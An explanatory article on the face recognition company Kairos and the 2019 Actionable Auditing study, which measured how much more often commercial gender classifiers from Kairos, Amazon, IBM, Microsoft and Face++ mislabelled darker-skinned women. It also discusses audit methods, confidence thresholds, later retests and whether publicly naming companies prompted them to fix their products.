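# Kairos and the 2019 Actionable Auditing study of bias in face analysis

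## Kairos, face analysis and the Gender Shades study

Kairos is a face recognition company that Brian Brackeen founded in Miami in 2012. Its software finds faces in pictures, matches them to people, and estimates attributes such as age and gender. In August 2018 the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested how often the software got gender wrong for different groups of people. They published the results in January 2019 in *Actionable Auditing*, the follow-up to *Gender Shades* (2018). In that earlier study, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. All three products got gender wrong far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

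Raji and Buolamwini mainly wanted to know whether publicly naming those companies had made them improve. For comparison, they added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. Kairos mislabelled 22.5% of the darker-skinned women. The result was awkward because Brackeen had spent the preceding months warning about this kind of bias and refusing to sell face recognition to the police.

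### What Kairos sold

Brackeen and a co-founder, Amanda McClure, met while working at Apple. They conceived Kairos in 2010 and incorporated it in March 2012, according to The Next Web's *Facial recognition startup Kairos chooses Miami as its global launching point* (2013). McClure had left by early 2013, and Brackeen had moved from San Francisco to Miami. The first product, TimeClock, let employees clock in with their faces, so nobody could clock in for an absent colleague. Brackeen thought this might save an employer up to 6% of payroll.

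Kairos' second product, Kairos ID, shaped the company. It was an API, an interface through which developers could send images to Kairos' software and get results back. A retailer or hospital could use it to add face recognition to its own program without building the technology itself. Kairos' *API Changelog* dates the general release to November 2013. Kairos added gender detection in December 2014, an API for reading emotions from video in January 2016, and ethnicity detection in February 2017.

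SiliconANGLE's *Kairos faces its most opportune blockchain moment* (2018) reported that Kairos's clients included retailers who tracked the age, gender and ethnicity of their shoppers, and film producers who wanted to read an audience's emotions. Brackeen told the site that Kairos could find one person in a billion in about a third of a second and be "99.8 or 99.9 percent sure" of the match. That figure was a single average for identifying people, so a customer counting women in a shop could learn little from it.

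Kairos was much smaller than the other companies in the two studies. It had 21 employees in October 2018, five of them in Singapore, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami facial recognition company Kairos replaces Brian Brackeen as CEO* (2018). It had raised $8.5 million before it began selling digital tokens to raise more, according to Biometric Update's *Kairos acquires startup EmotionReader as ICO approaches halfway mark*. In a post from late 2018, Kairos acknowledged that it had licensed much of its core technology from other vendors since 2012, so some of the errors its API made that summer may have come from other companies' models.

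Most of the public who encountered Kairos did so through a web app that guessed their ethnicity. Brackeen gave out its address on stage at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, and by the end of the year people had uploaded more than 10 million selfies, according to Kairos (2017). The app took one photograph and returned percentages for Black, white, Asian, Hispanic and "other". When Kairos introduced the feature to customers, it suggested that a shop could tailor its in-store messages to each shopper, or that a make-up brand could recommend products by skin tone. In the same post, Kairos quoted a television producer with one African-American and one Cuban parent, whose first reaction was "What the hell is this?!", and presented the producer's result as an example of the software's "great accuracy".

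Kairos closed the app in 2018. In its announcement, *Karios [sic] retires diversity recognition app*, the company accepted that some users would get "an inaccurate, and possibly offensive result".

### One photograph through the API

Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, sort the field by three questions: whether there is a face in the image, what kind of face it is, and whose it is. The API reference that Kairos publishes has a sample portrait, "Elizabeth", that goes through all of them. (The reference is a later edition than the one developers had in 2018, but the basic steps are the same.)

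A developer's program sends the picture to an address ending in /detect, and the software looks for a face. In the sample, it finds one, and the reply contains the corner and size of a box around the face, the positions of the eyes and chin, the angle of the head, and a confidence score of 0.99997. If the software finds no face, it returns an error message without a gender label, so there is no label to mark right or wrong.

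The same reply lists Elizabeth's predicted attributes, including her gender as female and her age as 26. The ethnicity scores are 0.42 for Hispanic, 0.26 for Asian, 0.16 for Black, 0.05 for white and 0.11 for "other", which add up to one. Each score expresses how strongly the software assigns the face to that category, not a share of the person's ancestry. Elsewhere in the reference, a reply for the same picture, time-stamped March 2021, gives an age of 17 and a Hispanic score of 0.99. Kairos had replaced its algorithms by then, which presumably explains the difference.

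All of this is face analysis in the narrow sense, meaning that the software estimates attributes from a face without identifying the person. One example is gender classification, the task in both *Gender Shades* and its follow-up, in which the software labels a face "male" or "female".

To use face recognition, a developer first enrols people in a gallery. A call to /verify checks a new photograph against one enrolled person (one-to-one, as when a phone unlocks for its owner), while /recognize searches the whole gallery (one-to-many, as when police search a database of mugshots). In the sample search, Elizabeth's photograph returns Elizabeth with a score of 0.87 and another person, Rachel, with 0.64. Rachel is included because the default confidence threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match, is 0.60. A threshold of 0.65 would exclude her, and in a search of mugshots that difference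 can determine whether she becomes a suspect.

The two kinds of software also work differently inside. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that a classifier has its categories built in and needs only one image. A recognition algorithm has no category for any particular person. It turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two such lists, and produces a similarity score. (They use "face analysis" more broadly, for recognition as well.)

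Grother and colleagues also complained that people kept citing *Gender Shades* and its follow-up as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, though neither study had tested it. The complaint is fair, but when Grother and colleagues tested 189 recognition algorithms themselves, they found that the rate of false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Nobody can calculate a product's recognition errors from its gender classification errors. A product that mislabels the gender of one darker-skinned woman in five might confuse such women with each other often or rarely, and finding out which requires a separate test.

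### How Gender Shades measured the errors

Buolamwini started the project in 2016 as a master's thesis at the MIT Media Lab, after struggling with face detection systems, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, co-wrote the 2018 paper.

Buolamwini and Gebru had reason to distrust the existing test sets, which included so few darker-skinned women that software could fail badly on them with little effect on its overall score. By one estimate, Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. Buolamwini and Gebru graded the skin type of the people in two more sets. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed for geographic diversity, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin,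 and darker-skinned women made up 4.4%. In Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, 86.2% had lighter skin.

There was a further problem in how researchers collected such sets. Most large collections relied on face detection software to pick out usable pictures, so people whose faces the detector missed never got into the test. (IJB-A was an exception.)

Their replacement was the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament. Politicians are public figures, and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of skin types, so they chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three northern European countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) that ranked high for women in parliament. South Africa supplied 437 of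 the faces and Iceland only 63. The portraits are easy to analyse because the lighting is steady, the subjects face the camera, and their expressions are neutral or smiling. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

Gender Shades sorted faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories change from country to country, and people within one category can look very different. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled the portraits, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist gave the definitive grades. The study then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". A grade judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type, but most such errors don't change which of the two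 groups a face falls into. The scale is skewed towards lighter skin, as the authors acknowledged. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves the rest of the world's skin tones rather coarsely divided.

Gender Shades used the same two gender labels as the products it tested, and assigned them from names, titles and appearance. It noted that two labels leave out transgender identities, and that the companies never explained whether their software was meant to detect sex or gender identity.

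Gender Shades then split the faces by skin type and gender together, which revealed differences that the separate figures did not show. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 21.3% for women, but only 0.7% for darker-skinned men, the lowest of any group. Nearly all of its errors on darker-skinned faces were on women's faces.

The table gives each subgroup's share of the PPB and its error in the April and May 2017 test. Subgroup error is the share of the group's processed faces that received the wrong gender label.

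| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the PPB | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Microsoft, error | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++, error | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM, error | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The error gap between a product's worst and best subgroups was 34.4 percentage points for IBM and 20.8 for Microsoft. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors.

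The mix of people in an older test set could hide much of a classifier's error. If IBM's four error rates are applied to the mix in IJB-A, where 59.4% are lighter-skinned men, the overall error is about 5%, less than half the 12.1% on the PPB. This is a rough calculation, since IJB-A's photographs are less uniform and the software would probably have done worse on them.

Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, so photo quality could have explained the errors. The South African portraits were consistent and had the widest range of skin types. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft made no mistakes on anyone else.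 The comparison groups are small (the subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women), so those zeros deserve less weight than the high figures. The check also doesn't establish why the errors occur. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that skin colour itself may not cause the errors, since it may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

A developer using these products would have had little warning of the bias. None of the three companies had published its classifier's accuracy on the existing gender benchmarks. IBM returned a confidence score with each label, while Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label. IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a careful customer might have noticed a problem.

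Kairos was not in the 2017 test, though its API had offered gender detection for more than two years. Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM for their market share and their investment in AI, and Face++ to see whether software from a Chinese company would behave differently. Kairos therefore has no 2017 score to compare with the one it received the following year.

### Timeline

Actionable Auditing came out months after the test, and Kairos changed both its chief executive and its algorithms in between.

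- February 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru publish *Gender Shades*.
- 21 August 2018: Raji and Buolamwini run the follow-up test on all five companies' products. Brackeen is still chief executive of Kairos.
- Autumn 2018: Kairos removes Brackeen, who disputes the decision. The Miami Herald reports the change on 2 October.
- 15 October 2018: Kairos releases new algorithms, eight weeks too late for the test.
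- 24 January 2019: Raji and Buolamwini publish *Actionable Auditing*.

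## How the audit tested Kairos and what it found

Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos for the follow-up audit because Brackeen had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. They added Amazon because it was promoting its image analysis service, Rekognition, to law enforcement, and police in Orlando, Florida, had recently piloted it, according to *Study takes aim at biased AI facial-recognition technology* (Do, 2019). Since neither company was chosen at random, their results don't show how other sellers of gender classification would have done.

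Raji ran the tests as a summer intern at the MIT Media Lab, while still an engineering student at the University of Toronto.

### From photograph to error rate

The test didn't need Kairos's cooperation. Raji and Buolamwini used each product as an ordinary developer would, sending photographs to the API and recording the results, without access to the model or its training data. They call this a "carrier puppet" audit, in which the auditor acts as a developer whose app would pass any bias in the API to its users. Testing the API directly let them rule out errors introduced by a finished app. They also used the products only as advertised, since researchers who probe commercial software in other ways risk breaching its terms of service or US computer misuse law.

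On 21 August 2018 they ran the PPB's 1,270 portraits through all five products. None of the companies had a copy of the set. If the software found no face in a portrait, Raji and Buolamwini left that portrait out of the company's results. If it found one, they took the gender label it returned (where there were confidence scores, the label with the higher score) and compared it with the label in the PPB. For each subgroup S they then calculated

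err(S) = 1 − P(prediction correct | face in S)

which is the share of the group's processed faces that got the wrong label. Suppose a product receives ten portraits of darker-skinned women, finds no face in two, labels six correctly and gets two wrong. Its error is two out of eight, or 25%. Someone who counted the missed faces as failures would put it at 40%.

(*Gender Shades* used the same measure but called it one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally refers to something else, the share of "female" labels that are right. Its tables seem to have the names of two measures swapped. Microsoft's listed "true positive rate" for women, 96.5%, is what the positive predictive value should be.)

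Leaving undetected faces out of the error rate makes software that misses them look more accurate, and this may have helped Microsoft. The PPB has 271 darker-skinned women. Amazon's 31.37% error rate on them is 85 out of 271, and IBM's 16.97% is 46 out of 271. Microsoft's 1.52% doesn't match any whole number of errors out of 271, but it does match 4 errors out of 263 or 264. That suggests Microsoft's software failed to process seven or eight of these women. Counting them as errors would raise its error rate to a little over 4%, about the same as Face++'s.

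### The August 2018 results

All figures are percentages. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published error rates and each group's size; Raji and Buolamwini did not publish intervals.

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | 95% interval for darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.6 to 3.8 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 to 7.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
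| IBM | 4.41 | 16.97 | 13.0 to 21.9 | 0.26 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | 6.60 | 22.50 | 17.9 to 27.9 | 0.00 | 22.50 |
| Amazon | 8.66 | 31.37 | 26.1 to 37.1 | 0.00 | 31.37 |

All five products did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. (Some press coverage got one of Amazon's figures wrong. Do put its error for all women at 29%, but the paper's figure is 18.73%, which VentureBeat gave correctly as 19%.)

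Kairos had an overall error rate of 6.6%, but its errors were spread very unevenly across groups. The counts below were reconstructed by multiplying Kairos's published error rates by the size of each group in Buolamwini and Gebru, assuming the software processed every face.

| | Faces in the PPB | Kairos's error | Wrong labels (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 22.5% | 61 |
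| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 1.3% | 4 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 6.4% | 19 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0 |
| All faces | 1,270 | 6.6% | 84 |

The counts match Kairos's other published error rates for all women (14.1%), all men (0.6%) and lighter-skinned people (2.8%). For darker-skinned people, the counts give 11.0%, but the paper reports 11.1%. A single undetected face could explain the difference.

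About 73% of Kairos's errors fell on darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the faces. Of the 84 people it mislabelled, 80 were women. Skin type made little difference among men, but among women the error rate was much lower for those with lighter skin. The error rate for darker-skinned women was nearly three times the roughly 8% expected if the effects of gender and skin type had simply added up.

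The 13.5-point gap between women and men was wide even compared with older software. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2015 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that found nine gender classifiers were 1.8 to 12.5 points less accurate on women than on men. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is rough.

Kairos had customers for exactly this feature. At the August error rates, a shop that used it would have recorded about 225 of every 1,000 darker-skinned women as men, and few if any lighter-skinned men as women. (Zero errors in 385 faces is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.)

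### Which differences between companies are solid

The test included only 271 darker-skinned women, so some of the ranking could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Kairos's error rate on this group is about 18% to 28%. That is well above the error rates of Microsoft and Face++, so Kairos was almost certainly worse than both on faces like these.

On darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 8.9 percentage points higher than Kairos's. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 16 points, so Kairos was probably better. IBM's error rate was 5.5 points lower than Kairos's, but the interval runs from about −1 to 12 points, so the test doesn't settle whether IBM was better on this group. Across all 1,270 faces, IBM made about 56 mistakes and Kairos about 84, which is clearer evidence that IBM was better.

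These intervals treat each company's result as a separate sample, although all five products labelled the same portraits. A face-by-face comparison would be more precise, but the published percentages don't allow one. The intervals also account only for chance variation in which faces were included. Members of six parliaments aren't a random sample of any wider population, so a product's error rate on the general public could lie outside its interval.

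### Confidence thresholds and software versions

The day after the study appeared, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called it misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He complained, among other things, that the paper did not state a confidence threshold, which he said readers needed to interpret the results.

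A confidence threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM ran its own version of the *Gender Shades* test and reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini, who counted every label, measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only results above 99% confidence.

Both figures can be right. As an invented example, suppose a system mislabels 17 of 100 darker-skinned women, and that 42 of the 100 score below the threshold, including 15 of the 17. Of the 58 who remain, two are mislabelled, an error rate of 3.4%. But the other 42 have no usable label, so a shop that applied the threshold would leave them out of its customer count. The error rate for faces that score above a threshold therefore means little without the share of each group that clears it.

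Counting every label also seems the fairer test of what developers received. In 2017, customers of Microsoft and Face++ had no gender scores to apply a threshold to. AWS recommended its 99% threshold for police use of face recognition, which the audit hadn't tested.

Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Kairos could have made a similar objection, because it had released new algorithms in October. The complaint is accurate, and the August results can't be taken to describe either product in January 2019, when the paper came out, but they still describe what customers were getting in August.

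AWS reported testing the newer version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the ethnicities. The set is far larger than the PPB, but AWS gave no error rates and didn't say whether it had looked at women separately within each group. Combining the sexes can hide a high error rate for women. For example, Kairos's error rate was 22.5% for darker-skinned women but 11.1% for darker-skinned women and men together.

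### Two labels for gender

Another objection is that the audit was too lenient because it kept the two gender labels of *Gender Shades*. A product could score 100% and still mislabel transgender people, and it would have no correct label for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), prepared for a US House of Representatives hearing, Buolamwini acknowledged that nobody yet had systematic figures on how often face-based identification fails for transgender and nonbinary people. She also pointed to reports that Uber had deactivated the accounts of transgender drivers.

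Using two labels can be defended because the companies sold products with those two labels, and an auditor can check a product against its own categories without endorsing them. That seems right, but it means the 22.5% figure measures only how badly Kairos did at the task it had set itself, and a lower figure would not have addressed objections to the task.

### Gender classification is not face recognition

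In the AWS post, Wood mainly objected that "Actionable Auditing" described weaknesses in "facial recognition products" but had tested face analysis. Grother and colleagues made a similar objection later that year.

Amazon was right on the technical point, and some of the public comments on the study went further than its evidence. Raji told Do that the technology "could lead to misidentification of suspects" because it doesn't characterise Black faces well. That is possible, but the August test doesn't establish it. In the later, expanded version of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini themselves warned against assuming that a company that improves at gender classification has also improved at other tasks.

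Buolamwini made two replies in her testimony. The first was that recognition is only one of several face analysis tasks, and the others can do harm too. She cited a report that IBM had equipped New York police with tools for searching video by skin tone. This is a good reason to regulate face analysis, but errors in classifying gender still don't measure errors in recognition.

Her second reply was that matching a face against thousands or millions of others is much harder than choosing between two labels, and even on that easier task, the error in *Gender Shades* for women with the darkest skin reached 47%, close to what a coin toss would produce. But software built for the harder task can be very good at it, which weakens her argument. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the scientists behind NIST's tests, describes hiding a 2004 portrait of himself among those of 12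 million other people. Current algorithms picked it out from a photograph of him in full profile, and from another taken 17 years later.

The objection matters less for Kairos than for Amazon because the audit tested gender labels, which Kairos sold to retailers. The controversy over Amazon's Rekognition was about police identifying suspects, which the audit didn't test.

### What NIST's recognition tests have found since

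Recognition algorithms have improved a great deal since the NIST report of 2019, but the differences in false matches between groups have not gone away. (NIST's current face analysis tests cover age estimation, photo quality and faked or blended images, but not gender, so they offer no update on what Raji and Buolamwini measured.)

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of one-to-many search. NIST built a gallery from the border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults and searched it with about 858,000 good-quality pictures of the kind people submit for visas. It grouped people by sex and by region of birth, using four regions as a stand-in for ethnicity. In this test, a false positive is a match above the threshold that the software returns for someone who isn't in the gallery.

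In the examples that NIST highlights, false positives were about 19 times as common for West African women as for East European women, and about 200 times as common for East Asian women. With one algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

NIST cautions that the multiples depend partly on who is in the gallery. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to resemble someone in it, which partly explains the figure of 200. It contained only 10,675 West African women, so their figure of 19 probably understates how much more easily the software confuses any two of them.

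One-to-one comparisons avoid the problem, because each involves only two people. Grother gives results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, which compared pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. It wrongly matched about 1 pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Age accounts for some of that gap, since false matches are generally more common among the old and the very young. Among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, it wrongly matched about 1 pair in 200.

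Better photographs won't fix these false matches between different people, which occur even in pristine images. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting, such as underexposure of dark skin, mostly makes the software fail to match two pictures of the same person. One cause of false matches is having too few images of a group in the training data. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

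False face recognition matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking while she was eight months pregnant.

Grother uses an invented example to show how a difference in false match rates affects search results. A database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software confuses people in the first group once in 100,000 comparisons and people in the second once in 10 million. An operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database. The searches produce about 200 false positives for the first group and 8 for the second.

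## Whether public naming made companies improve

Raji and Buolamwini argue that *Gender Shades* pushed Microsoft, IBM and Megvii to fix their products, and that naming the companies publicly helped. All three released new software within about six months of receiving the results, and the new versions made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Kairos and Amazon, which *Gender Shades* hadn't named, had the highest error rates in August 2018. This pattern is consistent with the argument, but it has several other possible explanations.

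### Disclosure borrowed from software security

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, give it time to confirm and fix the flaw, and then publish the flaw and the vendor's name. The private period lets the vendor work without a public dispute, and the prospect of publication discourages it from ignoring the report.

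Buolamwini and Gebru treated bias in much the same way. On 19 December 2017 they sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii a version of their paper without the companies' names. (Their Q&A page gives the date as 22 December.) A *New York Times* article made the names public on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February, along with IBM's own results for its updated software.

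Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the study named several companies at once. When three companies are named in the same table, one company's improvement makes the other two look worse. Anonymous results would not embarrass any company, and a company named alone would have no rival to fall behind.

### What changed by August 2018

The table counts days from 19 December 2017 to each company's new release. Error gaps are in percentage points.

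| | Days to new release | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Fall (points) | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% | 16.97% | 17.73 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.52% | 19.28 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 190 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 | 33.7 | 3.6 |

These falls in error are too large to be due to chance. Even IBM, which improved least, went from about 94 wrong labels on 271 darker-skinned women to 46. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so none of the companies improved on darker-skinned women by getting worse on other people. Because the portraits hadn't changed, poor lighting or image quality can't have made the darker-skinned faces impossible to classify.

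Megvii improved the most and said the least. Buolamwini had heard nothing from the company by 6 February. On 27 June, Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that Megvii had still not said whether it would improve its classifier. By the count in the table, it released the new version that same day. (Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources, so Megvii may have said more in Chinese.)

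### Kairos and Amazon as the comparison group

To credit naming with the improvement, one has to know what would have happened without it. The usual method, called difference in differences, subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated one:

effect = (named 2018 − named 2017) − (unnamed 2018 − unnamed 2017)

Raji and Buolamwini had three of these four numbers. They lacked the fourth because nobody had run Kairos or Amazon on the PPB in 2017. They acknowledge that the two companies' rate of change is therefore unknown.

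Amazon's and Kairos's error rates for 2017 are missing, but both companies probably improved by less than the average named company. The named companies' error on darker-skinned women fell by 22.5 points on average. For Amazon to have matched that, its software would have had to mislabel about 54% of these women in 2017, which is worse than guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 45%, well above any of the three products in *Gender Shades*. Kairos could still have matched IBM's improvement if it had started at 40%.

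*DAGER* (2017), a paper from the rival vendor Sighthound, also gives a hint of Kairos's earlier accuracy. It compared gender classifiers on Adience, an older benchmark of mostly lighter-skinned faces. Kairos labelled 84.7% of the faces correctly, Face++ 83.0% and Microsoft 90.9%. If Kairos and Face++ were also about equally accurate on darker-skinned women, then Face++ became far more accurate than Kairos on that group after *Gender Shades* named it. That assumption is very uncertain, since Adience contains few such women and Sighthound had its own product to sell.

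Five companies is also a very small sample. If naming had no effect and all five had started out alike, the three named companies would still have taken the top three places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five.

Kairos's case suggests that awareness alone is not enough. The company knew about *Gender Shades* and responded publicly, yet its product still had a 22.5-point gap on 21 August 2018, more than six months after the study named other companies. This doesn't show that naming Kairos would have closed the gap sooner. Kairos released new algorithms on 15 October, about eight months after the names became public. Microsoft and Megvii took four and a half months, but the named companies also had seven weeks' private notice.

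Amazon updated its software in November, according to AWS. Both companies had thus released new versions before *Actionable Auditing* named them in January 2019. The comparison might have looked quite different if Raji had run the test in December instead of August.

### Updates already under way, and company size

IBM is the weakest of the three examples. Its new release came two weeks after the names became public, which is very little time to build a new model. In its reply to Buolamwini and Gebru, IBM wrote that it had been working on the new version for "the past nine months", which puts the start around May 2017, long before it received the results. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said the model wasn't specifically a response to their paper, though IBM had checked it against its benchmark, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in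 commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

The changes in IBM's errors fit the claim that its repair was already under way, although any company whose faults are exposed by a study has an obvious motive to say so. IBM's wrong labels on darker-skinned women fell by half, from about 94 to 46, while those on everybody else fell from about 60 to 10. Darker-skinned women's share of the errors therefore rose from 61% to 82%, which looks more like the result of a general overhaul than of a repair aimed at them.

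Microsoft is a better example. In June 2018 it presented its update as an answer to "recent concerns" about gender and skin tone, and said its engineers had focused on getting better results for all skin tones. But publicity may not have been the cause. Microsoft had told Buolamwini by early February that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, and it may have had other reasons to listen, since Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when Gender Shades came out.

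The study also can't separate the effect of public naming from the effect of the private notice that came before it. IBM researchers were collecting the parliamentary portraits for their own tests in January 2018, before any newspaper had named the company.

Company size doesn't explain the ranking. Amazon is comparable in size to IBM and Microsoft, yet it had the highest error rate. Size might explain the result for Kairos, a small private company.

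### Tuning to the benchmark

A company could also have raised its score by training on the test images, without improving its product much. No company had the PPB itself, but the *Gender Shades* paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild it.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), IBM researchers Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues assembled 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and labelled them by hand. IBM doesn't seem to have tuned its product to those portraits. The August 2018 version misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women, close to the 17% in the audit.

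Tests on other faces are more informative. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reported an October 2019 test of Microsoft, Amazon and, for the first time in any audit, Clarifai on CelebSET, a set of 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) retested Amazon and Microsoft on the PPB and also tested them on MORPH, a large collection of mugshots. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) added Face++ and two more photo sets, FairFace (ordinary Flickr pictures) and the Chicago Face Database (studio portraits).

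The table gives each product's error gap in gender classification, in points. The sets define their groups differently, so only large differences mean much.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPB, August 2018 | 1.52 | 31.37 | 3.6 | not tested |
| CelebSET, 2019 (Raji and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.50 | not tested | 19.10 |
| PPB, 2021 (Qiu and colleagues) | 6.6 | 3.0 | not tested | not tested |
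| MORPH, 2021 (Qiu and colleagues) | 3.5 | 6.6 | not tested | not tested |
| FairFace, 2021 (Jaiswal and colleagues) | 20.2 | 10.0 | 15.8 | not tested |
| Chicago Face Database, 2021 (Jaiswal and colleagues) | 0.96 | 7.69 | 21.25 | not tested |

Amazon's improvement looks real, since its gap was 10 points or less on every later dataset. Some of its new score on the PPB may still come from tuning to that benchmark. Qiu and colleagues suspected that companies had by then trained on the PPB's portraits. Amazon classified 96.7% of the darker-skinned women correctly, compared with 80.4% for a classifier they built without using the PPB.

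Face++ is the more worrying case. Its gap was 3.6 points on the PPB but 21.25 on the Chicago portraits, where it did worst on Black women. Image quality is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because the portraits are high-resolution and have standard lighting. Either the 2018 repair did little for faces unlike those in the PPB, or a later version undid it.

Raji and colleagues took the contrast with Clarifai as further evidence that audits work, because the two companies with earlier public audits had almost no gap. But Clarifai, like Kairos, has no earlier score, so both comparisons have the same weakness.

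They also found that the repairs were narrow. When the products estimated age instead of gender, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and darker-skinned women again came off worst. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may only move companies to fix the task under audit. (The celebrities' average age differed from group to group, which could account for part of the gap.)

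The same narrowness applies to groups of people. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that Amazon's and Clarifai's gender labels were less accurate for people with Down syndrome, a group the earlier audits hadn't examined.

None of these retests included Kairos. Raji and colleagues report that after the follow-up audit Kairos put its services behind an "expensive paywall", and that IBM removed face recognition from its public API in September 2019. Both changes make the software harder to audit, though large customers may still use it. The Algorithmic Justice League has also stopped distributing the PPB, because European data protection law now covers many of the portraits. Kairos's October 2018 algorithms may have closed the gap, but outsiders would now find it hard to test them on the same faces.

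Writers on auditing still treat *Gender Shades* as a success. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says it "pressured companies to act". Other recent work is less positive about legally required audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of New York City's rules for hiring software, under which an audit can satisfy the law without fully testing for bias. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared audit reports on large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that their methods and technical depth varied widely. These papers address the quality of audits rather than whether companies change their products afterwards, though an audit that misses bias can't show a company what to fix.

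### More varied training data as the remedy

The companies mostly blamed their data. Puri said IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types". Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark datasets and begun collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age.

Besides changing their training data, IBM switched to a different neural network and Microsoft improved its classifier. Raji and Buolamwini point out that outsiders couldn't see what the new training sets contained, and so couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from them. Balanced data evidently wasn't enough for IBM, whose product still mislabelled one darker-skinned woman in six.

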